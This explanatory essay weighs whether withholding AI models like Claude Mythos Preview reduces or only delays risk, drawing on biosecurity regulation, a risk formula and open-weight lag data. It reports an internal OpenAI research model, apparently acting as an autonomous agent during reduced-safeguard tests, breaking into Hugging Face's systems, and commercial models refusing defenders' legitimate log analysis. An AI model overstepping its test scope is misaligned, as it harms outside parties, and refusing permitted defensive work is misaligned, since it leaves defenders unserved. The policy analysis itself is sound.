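# Whether restricting public access to AI models reduces risk or only delays it

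## What it means to restrict access, for AI models and for pathogens

An access restriction is any rule that keeps some people from using an AI model, a pathogen or a research result that others may use. Developers and governments adopt such rules to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, but people disagree about whether the rules lower the total chance of harm or only delay the harm. On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, but withheld it from the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its staff had used early versions since February 24, and a small number of partner organisations received the model for cybersecurity work only.

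A restriction reduces risk if less risk remains even after it ends or after someone else builds an equivalent model. It only delays risk if the same risk starts later. It can also displace risk, because excluding outsiders can raise the risk inside the institutions that keep access. Restrictions on AI models are too recent to have much of a record. The United States has regulated access to dangerous pathogens since the 1990s, so most of the long-run evidence on rules of this kind comes from the life sciences.

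### Forms of access to a model

Developers usually allow some kinds of access to a model and restrict others. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks access down into which part of the model is available, what people may do with it, and which group of people gets it. The parts include the outputs, the code, the training data and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. People may be allowed only to send questions and read answers, or also to inspect the model's internals or fine-tune it (train it further). A developer can therefore give the public a chat window, let an outside safety institute run deeper tests and keep the weights to its own engineers, all with the same model. Most arrangements take one of four forms, ranging from closed to open.

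The most closed form of access is internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model inside the company, before or without a public release. Anthropic said it used Mythos Preview heavily in this way for coding, generating data and other work that the model does with some independence. Before giving its wider staff access to an early version, the company held a 24-hour internal review, its first of that kind, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Developers may also hold more dangerous versions than any they offer customers. Training Mythos Preview, for example, produced a "helpful only" version with no safeguards.

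Under vetted access, a developer lets people or organizations use a model once they have passed a check on who they are or what they want it for. The model usually stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and users send it requests. The developer often relaxes the model's refusals for vetted users, so they can do more with it than the public can. This arrangement depends on the developer being able to see what users do. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that the company's more permissive models might come with limits on uses it cannot observe, such as those through accounts for which it retains no data.

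When a model is public but safeguarded, anyone can use it through a website or a programming interface, and the developer relies on refusal training, filters and monitoring to stop harmful requests. Open-weight models are the most open form. Anyone can download, run and alter their weights, and can also train the safeguards away.

A developer can revoke every form of access except downloadable weights. It can close an account, tighten a filter or switch off a hosted model. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can share them worldwide, and the developer can no longer see who is using the model or for what. Kembery and colleagues point out that there is then no way to retract the model, so a single bad decision could pose a threat indefinitely. Even for hosted models, revocation stops further use but does not recover the attack code or instructions that a user has already obtained.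 It also works only if the weights stay secret, because a thief who copies them has, in effect, an open-weight model.

Governments can impose most of these arrangements by law. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a review of policy options by an agency of the US Department of Commerce, lists bans on distributing weights, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and compulsory staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps while watching for harm. NTIA includes lost transparency and slower safety research among the drawbacks. It also notes that the risks will persist whatever the United States does if other countries with capable developers do not restrict weights too. Kembery and colleagues add that tight restrictions on access can concentrate power over the technology in a few hands.

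### From GPT-2 to the restricted models of 2026

Staged release goes back to GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would publish a much smaller version and withhold the full model, for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, including fake news, impersonation and phishing messages. OpenAI presented the restriction as a way to buy time. It wrote that other researchers could reproduce the work, and that it hoped to limit the number of organisations that would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

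In May OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters and shared larger ones with partners in AI and security research. Solaiman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the release was staged to allow time for risk and benefit analyses between model sizes. OpenAI released a version with 774 million parameters in August and reported that it had by then spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some organisations able to build such models also withheld their largest versions, so models that had been replicated were not all published immediately.

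OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, including its weights, in November 2019. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat and that motivated actors could build such models without its help. One of its research partners, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. The lack of visible harm could equally mean that the restriction worked or that the model was never very dangerous. In a 2019 comment included in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the engineer Chip Huyen doubted that the staged release had helped much, because the work was so easy to replicate, but thought it might be useful as a precedent.

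For several years, few followed it. According to The Decoder, the industry settled on testing models, adding safeguards and then releasing them. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through a programming interface and ChatGPT as a public product, and Meta released its LLaMA models openly.

AI companies returned to withholding models from the public in April 2026, when they introduced three restricted models in ten days. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to defenders of important software through a programme called Project Glasswing. On April 14, OpenAI offered vetted security firms and researchers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security-related requests. Two days later, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a model for biology and drug discovery that only approved organisations may use.

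The case for withholding was more concrete than in 2019. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious software flaws, one of them 27 years old. But Anthropic, like OpenAI before it, expected the capability to spread soon. It said it hoped to eventually offer models of the same class widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

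### The vocabulary of dangerous biology

Dual-use research is work done for legitimate purposes whose results could also help someone cause harm. Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, gives several examples from the early 2000s. One team built a polio virus from published sequence data and mail-order supplies, and another reconstructed the extinct 1918 influenza virus. A third paper involved no organism, only a mathematical model of how botulinum toxin could contaminate the US milk supply. Because almost any biological research could conceivably be misused, US policy concentrates on "dual-use research of concern", meaning work that one can reasonably expect to produce knowledge or products that someone could use to cause serious harm with little or no modification.

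Gain-of-function research is a wide category too. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, describes it as research that alters an organism's genes to create or enhance a trait. Modifying a bacterium to digest crude oil would qualify. The dispute is about the small subset of experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread between mammals or evade a vaccine. Scientists who defend this work hope to recognise dangerous mutations before they arise in nature. GAO found general agreement that this work has advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people, but not on whether it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. The names and boundaries of the subset have changed repeatedly, so rules that rely on them have covered different experiments at different times.

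Biosafety is protection against accidents with dangerous organisms, and biosecurity is protection against their theft or deliberate misuse. The SARS virus escaped twice from a Beijing laboratory during the epidemic of 2003 and 2004, infecting nine people and killing one. That was a failure of biosafety, but it would have been a failure of biosecurity if someone had carried the virus out on purpose. Some measures serve both purposes, such as locking and sealing a laboratory, but a background check on a scientist does nothing to prevent a spill.

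The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on these matters but cannot issue orders. The government set it up in 2004 after a National Research Council report recommended such a body. According to its official NIH page, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the board can have up to 25 voting members, but the page names only five and lists no meeting after November 2024.

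### Where life-science rules act

US rules and guidance for hazardous biology apply at several different points between an idea and a possible harm:

- The material: federal law allows only registered laboratories to hold select agents, a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins that includes anthrax and the Ebola virus.
- The person: scientists who want to work with select agents must first pass a background check.
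- The experiment's funding: agencies can refuse to pay for it. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers experiments that make an agent more harmful or more transmissible, or that bring back an extinct one, where serious consequences for society could follow.
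- The publication: journals can ask for extra review or for cuts, and the NSABB can advise them, as it did over two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012.
- The DNA order: companies that make DNA to order can check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens.

The points of control differ in what they can still prevent. Funders can refuse support before the dangerous organism exists, but by the time anyone objects to publication, it has been made and several people know how to make it. DNA screening can work against someone who has evaded all the other controls, provided that person needs to buy DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends combining such screening with safeguards on AI models, and extending oversight to the benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. Responsibility is spread just as widely, and *The Past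 and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites a World Health Organization framework that divides it among scientists, institutions, funders, publishers, governments and private companies.

### How far the comparison holds

In 2019, OpenAI pointed to biotechnology as a field with long experience of debating responsible publication. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues that decades of US regulation of biological research have shown what works and what doesn't, so rules for AI need not start from nothing. Under its most recent assignment, the NSABB, which advises the US government on biosecurity, is to study AI models for biology, including "structured access", which means letting people use a model under controls without handing it over.

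Pathogens and capable AI models both have legitimate users who need the hazardous thing itself. Vaccine researchers need live virus, and people who defend software need a tool that finds the flaws an attacker would find. A total ban would prevent that work, so the usual compromise is to give expert institutions access and keep everyone else out. Things can still go wrong inside those institutions. The FBI's named suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, was a researcher at a US Army biodefence institute.

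The comparison is imperfect because pathogens are physical. Storing, growing and transporting a virus takes equipment and skill, while anyone with enough disk space can copy a model's weights exactly and at almost no cost. But much of the danger in biology also lies in information, and open weights are more like a published paper than a virus sample. Nobody can recall a published method or a downloaded model, and the polio experiment showed that scientists can build a virus from its genetic sequence.

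People can use a hosted AI model without possessing it, and its owner can record each request and cut off access immediately. A laboratory cannot share a virus on those terms. AI developers therefore have more control over access than biosafety officers ever had, as long as no one else obtains the model's weights.

Differences in who benefits from access and whom the rules cover further weaken the comparison. Pathogens are useful to a fairly small profession, but Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, so withholding it kept its help with ordinary programming and research from the public along with its skill at attacks. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* notes that many of the earlier oversight frameworks covered only government grantees and left much of the private sector to voluntary commitments. The developers of the restricted models of 2026 are private companies, so a threat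 to withdraw research grants would hardly affect them. Even the funding policy of July 2026 leaves purely computational research mostly outside its prohibitions.

The biological record cannot show how many attacks or outbreaks the rules prevented. Bioterrorist attacks are so rare that estimates of the risk rest on models rather than counts, and Resnik reports that experts differed by several orders of magnitude over the accident risk of the disputed bird flu experiments. The record is a better guide to how restrictions operate in practice, including who complied with them and what got past them.

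## How to tell reduction, delay and displacement apart

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a restriction, so anyone who wants to know whether it lowered the total risk has to rely on estimates. A short calculation shows where those estimates come in. It has five inputs:

- a is the yearly chance of a disaster from outsiders once they have access.
- d is the number of years the restriction lasts.
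- f is the share of the outsider risk that is left once defences have improved.
- b is the yearly chance of a disaster that the restriction adds inside the institutions that keep access.
- T is the number of years under consideration.

If the yearly chances are small, the restriction lowers the total risk when

(T − d)fa + Tb < Ta

The right side is the risk with no restriction. On the left side, outsiders have access for only T − d years, and better defences cut their yearly risk from a to fa, but insiders add b every year. Adding yearly chances overstates the total risk when those chances are large. If the years are independent, the exact chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − a)^T without the restriction and 1 − (1 − fa)^(T − d) × (1 − b)^T with it.

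The calculation favors restriction by assuming that outsiders pose no risk while the restriction lasts. But it also counts the extra insider risk for all T years, including those after the restriction has ended, which makes restriction look worse.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that outsiders with access have a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, that the period is five years, and that any restriction lasts one year.

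| Case | Chance of at least one disaster in five years |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 9.6% |
| One-year delay, nothing else changes | 7.8% |
| One-year delay, and defences halve the later risk | 3.9% |
| The same, with 0.5% a year added by insiders | 6.3% |
| The same, with 2% a year added by insiders | 13.2% |

The delay alone removes one year of exposure, and most of the gain comes from the better defences. An extra 0.5% a year from insiders cancels less than half of that gain, but an extra 2% makes the total risk higher than with no restriction. The break-even point is about 1.2% a year. But if the extra 2% stopped when the restriction ended, the five-year total would be 5.9%, and the restriction would still be worthwhile.

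Delay alone removes a smaller share of the total risk over a longer period, because that share is roughly the length of the delay divided by the length of the period (d/T). With the same invented numbers, a one-year delay removes 19% of the risk over five years, 9% over ten years and 4% over twenty. If the restriction also halves the risk after the delay, it removes about half of the total over twenty years. Someone who cares only about the next two years can therefore reasonably value a delay that removes very little of the risk over a generation.

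Even the one-year saving depends on the danger being spread evenly over time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as people remain in a vulnerable condition, from step risks, which are concentrated around a single event. The paper applies this distinction to the creation of superintelligent AI, but it also matters for model releases. If most of the danger from a hacking model falls in the first months after release, before software owners have repaired the flaws it can find, then delaying the release postpones the danger and reduces it only to the extent that people repair those flaws in the meantime.

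The length of the delay also differs between groups. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a similar capability. A state agency might steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a small group of volunteer software maintainers can do neither. In Commey's baseline, which is illustrative rather than measured, sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after about 1.43. Opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, may have hardly any substitute and so face a much longer delay. A careful version of the calculation would give each group its own a and d. It would also allow f to exceed 1, since a restriction that delays defenders longer than attackers can raise the later risk.

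### Displaced risk and untouched insider risk

Insiders would pose some yearly risk u even if everyone had access. This risk exists with or without the restriction, so it adds Tu to both sides of the inequality and doesn't affect whether it holds. The term b should include only displacement, the additional insider risk that exists because the restriction shut outsiders out.

Insider risk that an access restriction leaves unchanged may still need a separate control. A scientist who already works with anthrax, as the FBI's suspect in the 2001 letters did, poses the same threat whether or not the government bars other people from holding it. Background checks or a two-person rule might reduce that threat. Critics cannot count it as a harm caused by the access restriction, because lifting the restriction would not reduce it.

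Telling reduction, delay and displacement apart requires asking what the institution would have done without the restriction. An incident from July 2026 illustrates how hard that can be to answer. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for public download, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its production systems. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its internal cybersecurity tests, which it had run with reduced safeguards. In August it named IM1, a research model available only inside the company, as the main driver.

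Most of this case seems to belong outside b. A developer has to test a model before it can decide whether to release it, and OpenAI would probably have run similar tests even if it had meant to publish IM1 soon afterwards. If so, restricting access did not change the risk. The case resembles displacement because a model that nobody outside could use did damage from inside a company, but it would count as displacement only to the extent that OpenAI kept IM1 inside for longer, or used it more heavily, because it was not going to release it. Commey notes that the published accounts do not show that releasing weights to the public would have prevented the intrusion. The case is still a good argument for controls on internal testing.

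When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, the commercial models they used refused to help, apparently because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. Such refusals weaken defence, so they raise f rather than b in the calculation.

Vetted access raises a different difficulty, because whether an attack counts as displacement depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. Suppose an employee of an approved security firm uses a model with relaxed refusals, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, to attack one of the firm's clients. If the developer would otherwise have released that model to everybody, the employee would have had it anyway, and the restriction added no danger. If the developer would otherwise have offered only the ordinary version,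 the added danger is displacement, because the developer relaxed the refusals only once it could keep other people out. Anyone who estimates b therefore has to say first what policy they are comparing the restriction with.

### Two estimates for dangerous flu research

Biologists have made estimates of this kind for their own field, and the results were very far apart. In late 2014, soon after the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated the danger of accidents in such work. In the paper, potential pandemic pathogens are new microbes that are likely to be both virulent in humans and good at spreading between them, such as bird flu altered to pass between mammals.

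They started from US reports for 2004 to 2010, which recorded four infections of staff in biosafety level 3 laboratories (the second-highest level of containment) over 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year. They multiplied it by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak, which gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each laboratory-year. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and they assumed that between 1% and 60% of those infected would die. The result was an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (The paper gives 2 million deaths as the low end for a single pandemic, but its own inputs produce about 17 million, and the expected toll of 2,000 fits the larger number.)

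Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam who does this kind of research, replied a month later in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015). He used the same accident reports but adjusted them for the precautions in his own laboratory. He concluded that an infection that spread to others would happen there far less often than once in 33 billion years, and called the risk negligible.

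| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a staff infection per laboratory-year, before extra precautions | 0.2% | under 0.014%, for ten staff |
| Sealed cabinets, training and experienced staff | no adjustment | divide by 10 |
| Vaccination | no adjustment | divide by about 3 |
| Prompt antiviral treatment | no adjustment | divide by 5 |
| Chance that an infection spreads widely | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60%, before the steps below |
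| Treated and vaccinated staff shed less virus | no adjustment | divide by 100 |
| Quarantine after exposure | no adjustment | divide by 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not humans | no adjustment | divide by 2 |

The two estimates of a pandemic-starting accident differ by a factor of about 40 million. Only a factor of about 14 comes from different readings of the accident reports. Fouchier noted that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, and he counted risk per worker rather than per laboratory. The remaining factor of nearly 3 million comes from the precautions, and 100,000 of that is the product of three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how well the individual precautions worked, and said that the factor of 10 was an assumption.

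Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015) called that factor of 10 arbitrary, along with the factor of 100 for quarantine. They argued that prompt treatment and vaccination would more plausibly cut an infected worker's infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8 than by 100, and that Fouchier had counted some of the protection twice because many laboratories in the accident reports already used vaccines and drugs. They also objected that Fouchier used 1/n as the upper limit for the true infection rate when no infection occurs in n laboratory-years, since the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 3/n.

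Their most damaging point was that some accidents bypass the precautions altogether. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff had sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory, believing it was harmless. Sealed cabinets, vaccinated staff and quarantine do little to protect people in another building who do not know what they are handling. In his multiplication, Fouchier assumed that the precautions would each have to fail independently, but one labelling mistake can defeat nearly all of them. His figure is therefore not believable, even if his laboratory was much safer than average.

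The higher estimate is also uncertain, since the top of its range is 700 times the bottom. Lipsitch and Inglesby warned that it might overstate the risk, because most such work takes place in better-protected laboratories and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. The accident reports also don't show how often an infection would start an outbreak. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler and colleagues, 2013) notes that US laboratories reported 11 infections at all containment levels from 2004 to 2010. None of them killed anyone or spread to another person, so the chance of wider spread had to be estimated from simulations.

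A later risk estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific was far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's than to Fouchier's. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) reports Gryphon's estimate as a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious as accidents, which doubles the total. The top of the range is still 50 times the bottom.

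### What numbers could go into the AI case

Researchers have begun to make comparable estimates for AI, mostly for a, the risk from outsiders. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) studied the risk that individuals or very small groups would engineer a virus. He estimated that if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. His 90% range for the higher figure was 0.15% to 13%.

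The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) asked 46 experts to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

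The same survey provides a rough proxy for f. The median expert expected a yearly risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, falling to 0.4% with stronger safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders. After subtracting the 0.3% baseline from both figures, about a tenth of the added risk remains. But the safeguards included keeping model weights closed, which restricts access. The tenth therefore reflects both better defences and restricted access, whereas f should cover only the defences.

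Neither study estimates b. One can still work out how large b would have to be to cancel the benefit, because dividing the inequality by Ta turns it into

b/a < 1 − f(1 − d/T)

With a one-year restriction, a five-year period and defences that halve the later risk, the right side is 0.6, so the restriction helps as long as the insider risk it adds is less than 60% of the outsider risk. If a is within Righetti's range of 0.15% to 13%, the break-even value of b is between 0.09% and 7.8% a year, a range too wide to be much use as a target.

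The ratio is easier to argue about than either number alone. If insiders and outsiders could both cause a disaster by releasing the same virus, the disputed chance that it spreads multiplies a and b equally and cancels out. The ratio still depends on how well an institution's own precautions work, the input Fouchier and his critics disagreed about. An AI developer estimating b would also be tempted to multiply together the protection from monitoring, staff vetting and isolated test systems, but a thief who copies the weights, or a model that gets out of its test system, could evade several of these at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no personal stake in the outcome to direct the assessment, and that advice applies at least as well to a company judging the risks of its own unreleased model.

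The ratio may also change as models improve. *Who Should We Fear More*, a simple mathematical model of biological attacks, treats an attack as a chain of difficult steps. When there are many steps, a powerful actor is the most likely culprit, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits. An AI model that removes steps for the general public would therefore tend to raise a faster than b, which strengthens the case for restriction. Outsider risk also includes accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will bring more hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories into contact with dangerous materials, and most of them will mean no harm.

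### If a disaster cannot be undone

One objection is that averages mislead when a single disaster, such as extinction, may be irreversible, and that a restriction that might prevent one is justified despite almost any ordinary drawbacks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic model of pausing research, sets the value of everything after a civilisation-ending event to zero, so even a small yearly risk threatens the value of the whole future. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models will be too risky to release openly, at least at first, partly because nobody can undo the release.

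The calculation above already treats the first disaster as final, because it gives the chance of at least one disaster rather than an average of good and bad years. Higher stakes make it more important to choose the policy with the lower total risk, but don't show which policy that is. Insiders can also cause permanent harm. Commey includes a one-time cost for irreversible losses and tries 2,048 combinations of inputs. Controlled access comes out best in about 26% of the combinations where its own irreversible losses are in the lowest quarter of their range, and in about 13% of those where they are in the highest quarter. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Across all the combinations, controlled access comes out best in 8% with narrow ranges and 32% with wide ones.

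The objection does have force when one policy is easier to reverse than the other. A developer can lift a restriction next year if it proves unnecessary, but cannot recall published weights. When a and b are both very uncertain, this is a reason to delay publishing while evidence comes in, but only until someone else publishes an equivalent model. It also makes sense to calculate the sum separately for permanent and recoverable disasters, since a restriction might lower the chance of one while raising the chance of the other.

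## How long a restriction holds

An access restriction stops working once the people it excludes can get the same capability some other way. Another developer may build an equivalent model and perhaps publish its weights. A rival may train its own model on the restricted model's answers (distillation). Someone may steal the weights or use the model without permission. For each excluded group, the delay d in the calculation above is the time until the first of these routes opens to them.

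### Rival developers

Building an equivalent model takes researchers, data and a great deal of computing power, so only a few companies can do it quickly. Those companies are sometimes close behind one another. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives both models' scores on two hacking benchmarks. GPT-5.5 did worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits, which are pieces of code that attack a software flaw (41% against 57%), and about as well or slightly better on a set of security puzzles (71% against 66%). OpenAI cannot have developed such a model in sixteen days, so it must have been working on it before Anthropic's announcement.

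A rival that develops a comparable model may still limit outsiders' access, either by withholding the model or by releasing it with safeguards, as with the public version of GPT-5.5. But if even one capable developer publishes its model's weights, the restriction ends for everyone.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the leading closed model from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It combined scores from many benchmarks into one index and, for each day, found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open-weight model must have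 the higher score, the average gap is six months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, because the lag of the best open-weight model grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one.

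Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed models, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed models, and that the best American open-weight models are usually eight to nine months behind. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) also argued that any single number hides which capabilities the open models have matched. Florian Brand complained on a podcast from Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, that people choose benchmarks to suit their case, so one side can show that a new open model has reached the frontier while the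 other shows that it is a year behind.

All the calculated figures are measured backwards, from an open-weight model to the closed models it has matched. A developer considering a restriction needs to know how long others will take to match its newest model, which nobody can measure in advance. In one completed case, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the research firm SemiAnalysis found that the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had matched it by December, about seven months later.

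The published lags also start from a closed model's public release. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview in February, six weeks before the company announced it, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The developer's lead is therefore longer than the published lag. The restriction accounts only for the time after the developer would otherwise have released the model.

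### The lag on hacking and biology

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months on a different set of 291 tasks.

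The estimated lag depends heavily on the test, even for one model. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found it 3.4 months behind on a general index, but CAISI's general tests imply about six months.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
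| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| General tests (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Hacking tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

CAISI measured GLM-5.2 as closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. AISI treats its own figure for long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

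Z.ai's next model came much closer to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners evaluated it during that time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview had "now arrived". Z.ai had released its weights less than five months after Anthropic's announcement.

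That was faster than Epoch AI's estimate suggested, which had put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. But GLM-5.3 may not have fully caught up. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

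The lag also varies between hacking skills. According to Z.ai figures reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. At building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. An attacker needs both skills, so the similar scores at finding flaws overstate how far the capability has spread. Even so, GLM-5.3's exploits can be good enough to cause serious harm. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, starting from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

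There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 a few months behind on hacking and biology tasks. CAISI measured how often and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions, but did not check whether the answers were correct. AISI warns against extending its hacking results to other capabilities. A delay of four to seven months is therefore only a guess for a restricted biology model such as GPT-Rosalind.

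The general lag of open-weight models can overstate or understate how long a restriction holds. Epoch AI points out that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores, so the real gap may be wider than it looks. The lag in one skill can also differ from the general lag if a developer trains that skill intensively or leaves it out, as Moonshot did by removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

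Attackers may also find a weaker model more useful than a stronger one if the weaker model's safeguards are easy to remove. CAISI measured the hacking ability of the closed models with some of their safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do. Using more tokens (units of text that a model processes) on each task can also make up for some of the difference between weaker and stronger models. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a person 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, and tasks that take 10.5 hours with ten million.

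### Distillation, theft and unauthorised use

Distillation requires many answers from the stronger model and a base model good enough to learn from them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models on a large scale. Lambert believes that distillation has helped Chinese labs' benchmark scores but that closed models remain more robust in unfamiliar situations, according to bayesiansapien's (2026) summary of his *My Bets on Open Models, Mid-2026*.

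Withholding a model is a fairly good defence against distillation, because rivals cannot query it directly to collect answers to train on. They would have to get its answers through a vetted user or use those of a weaker public model. Safeguards also help, since a model that refuses to write attack code provides no examples of it. Distillation therefore probably helps rivals catch up with public models more than with restricted ones.

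A thief needs access to the systems that store the weights, or help from someone who has it, and enough hardware to run the model. Developers can make theft harder by keeping few copies, limiting which staff can reach them and watching for large data transfers. Weights can also leak without a break-in if a developer shares them with approved outsiders. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them for anyone to download. Thefts from a developer's own servers are harder to count because a successful thief has reason to hide them. A state that stole weights would also have little reason to publish them, so the theft could end the delay for that state without shortening it for anyone else.

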